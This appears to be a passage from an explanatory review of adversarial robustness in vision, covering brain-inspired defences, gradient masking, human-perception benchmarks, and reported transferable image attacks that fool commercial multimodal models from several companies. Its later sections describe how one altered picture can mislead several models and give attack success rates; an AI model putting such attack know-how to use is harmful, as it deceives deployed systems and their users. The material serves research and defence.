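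Adversarial training made the standard network less accurate on photographs with ordinary distortions such as noise and blur. The adversarially trained network was right only 32.5% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the standard network and 41.9% for the brain-inspired one. Adversarial training and brain-inspired design therefore suit different purposes. Piper and colleagues also trained their brain-inspired network on a wide range of randomly altered pictures. This raised its accuracy on distorted photographs to 53.2%, but a standard network with the same training reached 52.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the training.

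### A sharp centre and blurred surroundings

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) suggest that constantly seeing most of the world in low quality teaches people to ignore the fine patterns that attacks exploit. To test this, they trained networks on pictures that became blurrier and less colourful with distance from a chosen point. They also added random noise to imitate the irregular firing of cells in the eye. At test time, they gave the network five versions of each picture, each centred on a different point where a person would be likely to look.

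On ImageNet, the network with blurred surroundings averaged 17.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.1% for a standard network and 11.9% for one with the simulated V1. An adversarially trained network reached 43.5%, although the attacks changed the images only slightly (by at most about 2 of 255 steps in pixel value). On ordinary distortions, the network with blurred surroundings did better than the adversarially trained one, scoring 39.0% compared with 34.2%.

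Noise again helped most, followed by the varying blur. Blurring the whole picture evenly helped only slightly, so the contrast between the sharp centre and its surroundings seems to matter. Looking at several points also worked better than looking only at the centre.

Shah and Raj also tested for gradient masking in another way. They classified many noisy copies of each picture and used the results to calculate how much the picture could be changed, in any way, before the majority answer might change. This guarantee holds with high statistical confidence and doesn't depend on how good any attack is. The guarantee covered about as many pictures as had survived the attacks, and a version of the model trained without noise still achieved more than half of the guaranteed accuracy. Blur and reduced colour therefore appear to have a real effect, which makes this one of the better-supported links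 between a feature of human vision and robustness. The effect is still much too small to account for the difference between people and standard networks.

### Retinal connections and correlated noise

Neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the retina share electrical signals through channels called gap junctions, which smooth the image. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated these connections and passed greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures through them before classification. With this step, a ResNet-50 classified 47.5% of pictures correctly under a multi-step attack, and 83.1% after training on pictures with random black and white dots.

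These numbers should raise suspicion because, after the extra training, two of the three networks in the study did better under the multi-step attack than under a one-step attack, which is normally much weaker. Yue and colleagues then rewrote the simulated retina so that the attack's gradient could pass through it. The attacks then succeeded, because the smoothing had mostly hidden the gradient from the attacker rather than making the networks robust.

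The researchers suggest that the brain may benefit from a similar arrangement, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. But hiding the gradient only makes misleading images harder to find, without making perception more stable.

In the brain, random variations in different neurons are often correlated. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested correlated noise in a small network. They measured how altering pictures changed the activity of one layer, then added noise with the same pattern of correlations to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean pictures. Noise that varies most in the directions that attacks exploit is meant to teach the later layers to ignore those directions.

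On small greyscale pictures of clothes, with changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range, the network was 54% accurate with correlated noise and 26% accurate with noise that was equally strong overall but uncorrelated and uniform in strength. Correlations measured from one attack also helped against others, and those measured from pictures with simple random noise worked about as well. For ordinary distortions, however, the benefit rarely carried over from one type to another.

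The advantage of correlated noise was much smaller under an attack that doesn't use gradients. Gradient masking is one possible explanation. The result suggests that correlated noise can be useful in small networks, but inferring much about people would require adaptive tests on large photographs.

### Training on neural recordings

Researchers can also train a network to match the brain's activity directly, instead of choosing a feature to copy. In 2023, another team led by Dapello recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques and trained a network's late layers to respond to pictures more like the monkeys' neurons did, while the network continued to learn object recognition. Versions that matched the neurons better, including neurons from monkeys left out of the training, also behaved more like people and were more robust to attack.

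This is closer to a causal test than a comparison of existing networks, because the researchers changed how closely the networks resembled the brain. However, the benefits did not extend to kinds of object missing from the neural recordings, as they should have if the networks had become more like the brain in general. The researchers call for larger sets of recordings, which might fix the problem. The method may also have a limit, since single recording sites in the same brain area are themselves sensitive to small, targeted changes to an image.

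### Feedback that predicts earlier activity

Recurrent processing helps people recognise partly hidden objects, and a theory called predictive coding proposes one way in which feedback could work. Later areas predict the activity of earlier ones, and the brain uses the errors in these predictions to revise its interpretation. With a single unit at each stage, one update is

h_new = h + α w (r − w h)

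Here r is the activity of the earlier unit, h that of the later unit, w the strength of the feedback connection and α the size of the step. The later unit's prediction of r is w h, and its error is r − w h. Suppose r is 1, h is 0.4, w is 2 and α is 0.1. The prediction is 0.8, which is 0.2 too low, so h rises to 0.44 and the next prediction is 0.88. Repeating the update brings the prediction closer to r.

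In 2021, Choksi and colleagues added this process to two existing networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. At every step, each layer combined its previous activity with the signal from the layer below, the prediction from the layer above and a correction for its own prediction error. Huang and colleagues had built a related network in 2020 that alternated between classifying a picture and generating the activity it expected, until the two were consistent. Both teams reported that their networks were more robust to attack than ordinary feedforward networks.

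The update doesn't guarantee robustness. If a faint dog-like pattern appears in a picture of a cat, predictions from later layers that favour "cat" may weaken the pattern. But the error correction also pushes the later layers to account for whatever the earlier ones contain, including the misleading pattern. Which effect is stronger depends on the strength of the connections and on what the network has learned to predict.

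Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, tested a looser version of the idea, using feedback without explicitly subtracting a prediction from earlier activity. Their network runs five times on each picture and feeds part of its output back to the input. Each round contributes about 37% as much as the one before, so the result settles down. They tested the network with random noise and small training sets, but not with adversarial attacks.

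On shrunken ImageNet photographs without noise, the network with feedback was 41.8% accurate, compared with 36.3% for a feedforward version. With the strongest noise, accuracy was 27.8% with feedback and 26.0% without it. Calhas and Oliveira call the network with feedback more robust because it was more accurate at every noise level. But its accuracy fell by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for the feedforward version, so it was slightly less robust if robustness means how little accuracy falls. The network with feedback also uses more computation because it runs five times, and experiments with deeper feedforward networks have shown that more computation can help even without feedback.

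### Does more time to reason help?

Some language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can let them reason for longer. In 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this made two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to mislead. Longer reasoning lowered the success rate of many kinds of attack, often almost to zero, without any adversarial training for those tasks. There were important exceptions, and most of the tests used text.

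*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) notes that the benefit of extra reasoning fades when an attacker can use gradients or when the input includes images. It found that extra reasoning did little for one model that handles both images and text, but helped significantly once the researchers had made the part that processes images more robust. This is probably because the model reasons from what that part has extracted. If a perturbation has already turned a cat into a dog at that stage, the model has little information left to correct the mistake, however long it reasons. Reasoning usually didn't help models identify distortions in DistortBench either, although that is a different task from resisting attack.

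### Are more human-like models more secure?

Each of these experiments changes one feature of a few networks. In 2025, Hoak and colleagues instead compared the accuracy of more than 100 models under AutoAttack with their scores on about 100 tests, many of which measured how closely a model matched the brain or human behaviour. Average similarity to people was only weakly related to robustness, but some individual tests predicted robustness well, particularly those measuring how models respond to texture and shape.

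These are correlations, and robustness may cause the similarity instead of the other way round. In the 2020 comparison with V1, three networks trained to resist adversarial attacks predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the 27 networks without that training, although nobody had designed them to resemble a brain.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on other kinds of defence, doubts that imitating biology is the best way to make machines more robust. In Nautilus' *AI Researchers Fight Noise by Turning to Biology*, he argues that researchers don't understand the visual system, or how it learns, well enough to build a machine that shares its resistance to attack. He expects more progress from training on far more data. Larger training sets have already improved robustness to ordinary distortions more than any of the brain-inspired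 features described here.

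## Should human perception be the standard for machine robustness?

Researchers use human perception as proof that robust vision is possible, as the source of correct labels, and as a score for machines to reach. People are good evidence that a system can resist some attacks, and their judgements are a sensible source of labels for everyday objects. Human performance is much less useful as a target score, because nobody has tested people and machines under equally strong attacks, and equal scores would not mean they were equally secure.

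### Human vision as proof that robustness is possible

Before any program could recognise objects well, researchers expected it to be possible because brains already did it. Elsayed and colleagues apply the same reasoning to security. If the brain resists adversarial perturbations, they argue, then a defence is possible. If it doesn't, engineers should perhaps focus on systems that tolerate a classifier's mistakes.

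Apart from a slight bias, people withstand the small perturbations that researchers design with standard networks, which shows that a visual system can resist those perturbations. But people have faced only attacks transferred from networks, so experiments have not yet settled whether human vision would resist white-box attacks, which are designed using the internals of the system they target. A machine's defence has to resist those too.

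Stanislav Fort, who worked on both the multi-resolution defence and the study of perceptual manifolds, believes that no small change to an image could make a person see a cat as a rocket, even if attackers could compute how every pixel affects the brain's response. If he is right, the brain demonstrates robustness in a much stronger sense. Nobody has found such a change, but this is weak evidence for his view because attackers still lack a good model of the brain.

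Finding such changes would not prove that robust machines are impossible either. Machines don't necessarily share the brain's limits, and the best models already recognise some distorted images better than people do. The known impossibility results don't rule out a classifier that is robust on ordinary photographs.

Designing systems to cope with a classifier's mistakes makes sense in either case. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a voice assistant that notifies its owner whenever it receives a command, so nobody can give it a hidden command unnoticed. Similarly, a self-driving car has to handle a junction safely when the stop sign is missing, which also limits the harm if its classifier fails to recognise a sign.

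### Human judgement as the source of labels

Fort sees computer vision as an attempt to give machines the function in people's heads that turns an image into a category. Nobody can write this function down, so engineers convey it through labelled examples. The machine's function then agrees with the human one on most ordinary pictures, but attackers can search for images on which the two differ. On this view, an adversarial example is a mismatch between the two functions, and the human one is correct by definition. Salvatore and colleagues call this a warm-up problem for aligning AI with human values, which also requires good behaviour across a vast number of possible inputs.

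The definition works well when the question is what a picture looks like to people, but less well when the right answer does not depend on them. Elsayed and colleagues' example is deciding whether a number is prime, which people in a hurry would probably do badly. The same problem arises in some visual tasks, such as judging whether a mole is cancerous. A biopsy can establish the answer, and a machine that copied doctors' visual mistakes would be less accurate.

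However, scientists who want to explain human vision need models that make the same mistakes as people. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish a tool, which only has to be useful, from a model, which should predict what people do and help explain why. A network that is far more accurate than people could be an excellent tool but a poor model. They think current networks are promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects at a glance. They also warn against ranking models by a single score, because a model can be good for one purpose and bad for another.

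In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that a network can predict people's errors or brain activity well without using the same visual features as people, and that networks explain almost none of the findings of psychological experiments. Their criticism is a reason to doubt that a high benchmark score shows that a network sees as people do, but it does not affect whether the network is safe to use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* recommends measuring robustness and agreement with people separately.

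### Why people also stop near 90%

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues allowed each color value in a CIFAR-10 photograph to change by up to 8 of 255 steps. They found that some of these changes make the original label wrong, so even people would not get a perfect score.

RobustBench ranks networks on this test by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and lowers a network's score if another attack finds more errors. In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network was still in first place, with 73.71%. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scored 44.04%, and a standard network scored zero. The network in second place had reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a better-adapted attack reduced this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the best listed score was 42.66%. Progress on the CIFAR-10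 test seems to have slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 robust networks from the ranking, and the newest dated from 2024.

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more training data would close the remaining gap. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, and fitted a formula to the results. For artificial images of perfect quality, it is

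L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here L is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The researchers estimated the other values from their experiments. As N and D increase, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack.

Even getting close to that limit would be impractical with current methods. The researchers estimated that it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced AI chips. Their best network needed a little over 10^21 operations. The figure of 90% is uncertain because it relies on extrapolating to hundreds of millions of times more computation than they had tested.

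To find out why accuracy might stop there, the researchers looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled each one and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the original versions. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the picture seemed to clearly show a different object. The others did not clearly show any object.

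To estimate a human score for the whole test, the researchers assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. On average, people labelled about 1,675 of the other 2,629 correctly, so the estimated human score is (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000, or about 90.46%. The table also shows the scores without the invalid images.

| | All attacked images | Without the 727 invalid images |
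|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, upper estimate | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The close match between the human estimate and the predicted limit supports the researchers' explanation that invalid labels prevent a perfect score. But the match could be partly a coincidence, given the long extrapolation and the small number of labellers. The correction for invalid images also favours the network. The researchers looked for these images only among the network's mistakes, so removing them could only raise its score.

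The human figure of 90.46% is not comparable with the network's 73.71%, because the attacker designed every image to fool the network rather than people. The researchers note that the human figure does not show how people would perform if they were the target. A perfect score is therefore the wrong goal for this test, but the test provides no human score to replace it.

### Which attacks matter in practice?

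How robust a machine needs to be depends on what it is used for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists three common reasons to measure robustness: to track progress towards human abilities, to protect a system from real attackers, and to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search might find it.

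Gilmer and colleagues question whether protection against real attackers should focus, as it usually does, on changes too small for people to notice. They looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to make such changes, and could not find a convincing example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because viewers will accept a worse picture. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

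A network that resists small changes to an image may also still fail on other changes that people can easily ignore. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel value. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also tried drawing a line at a random angle across each digit. An attacker using this method would typically need only about six attempts to find an error, without knowing the network's weights.

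According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant limits on pixel changes to be an easily measured toy problem, and hoped that solutions would also work elsewhere. But the best solutions came from training directly for the test, and did not seem to work against other kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues agree that these limits don't match real threats well. They still consider the test useful, because a system that can't withstand small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

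An attacker may be able to succeed without altering an image, by submitting ordinary photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 test, the leading network misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered photographs, while the standard network misclassifies 5.22%, so an attacker would need about 16 attempts on average instead of 19.

Whether this cost is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. With changes of up to 8 steps, attacks cause errors on 26.29% of photographs for the leading network and on all of them for the standard one. If q is the share of images that come from an attacker who uses such changes, the leading network makes fewer errors overall when

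73.71q > 1.10(1 − q)

which means that q has to be greater than about 1.5%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison in which another robust network became worthwhile only when attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A human score would not help with this decision, which depends on the attackers a system is likely to face and the cost of its mistakes.

### Why equal error rates can mean unequal security

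In a section of the same paper that gives only his own view, Goodfellow argues that the number of possible errors usually matters little for security. It matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily, whether they are repeatable, and whether different models share them. A person and a network could make errors equally often and still differ greatly in these respects.

Suppose a network and each person misclassify 1% of the altered pictures an attacker might try. The attacker can test pictures privately on a copy of the network until one works. The same picture will then normally fool all 1,000 identical copies that receive it. If people's mistakes are independent, however, a typical picture will mislead about ten people out of 1,000. Having two people check each picture would reduce the chance that both are misled to one in 10,000, but a second copy of the network would add no protection.

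People share many weaknesses. Camouflage and disguises deceive many viewers, and the strongest image changes that Gaziv and colleagues designed made people choose something other than the original animal in about 90% of their answers. An attacker could also test pictures on paid volunteers before using them. Differences between people protect most against weak effects, such as a bias that changes a few choices in a hundred, because the attacker can't predict which viewers will make a mistake.

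A person who is unsure about a road sign can also move closer, see it from another angle or ask a colleague, any of which may provide new information. Looking at the same altered picture for longer is less reliable, since people still showed a bias with unlimited time. Engineers can give a machine some of the same protection by adding a second camera or another kind of sensor.

Using several models helps less if the same picture fools all of them. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports this weakness in commercial multimodal models, which handle both images and text. In its examples, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as a scene with elephants. An attacker may therefore be able to reuse one picture against several companies' models.

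The measured success rates vary widely. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average of 66.7% across five models from the same three companies, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the best attack succeeded only 3% to 15% of the time under a stricter definition that required a similarity score of at least 0.9. The models and attacks also differed, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

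Letting the models reason before answering did not consistently help. Under the stricter definition, the best attack's success rate fell from 3.8% to 3.3% for GPT-5.4, but rose from 12.1% to 15.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.0% to 4.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. For a model, reasoning longer about the same picture is not equivalent to a person getting a better view of the object.

Companies can, however, replace a vulnerable model. In tests of whether models could tell if a picture matched a text, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5 models were more robust than small GPT-4.1 models. People can learn to recognise particular tricks but can't replace their visual systems.

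This matters because people's security currently depends partly on secrecy. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that an attacker knows how a defence works. They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, like an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it. Attackers can't currently extract the details of a person's visual system, but the person couldn't replace those details if they leaked. If researchers built an accurate enough model of human vision, attackers could use it to test pictures privately, as they already do with copies of networks. Any weaknesses that most people share would then be much easier to exploit.
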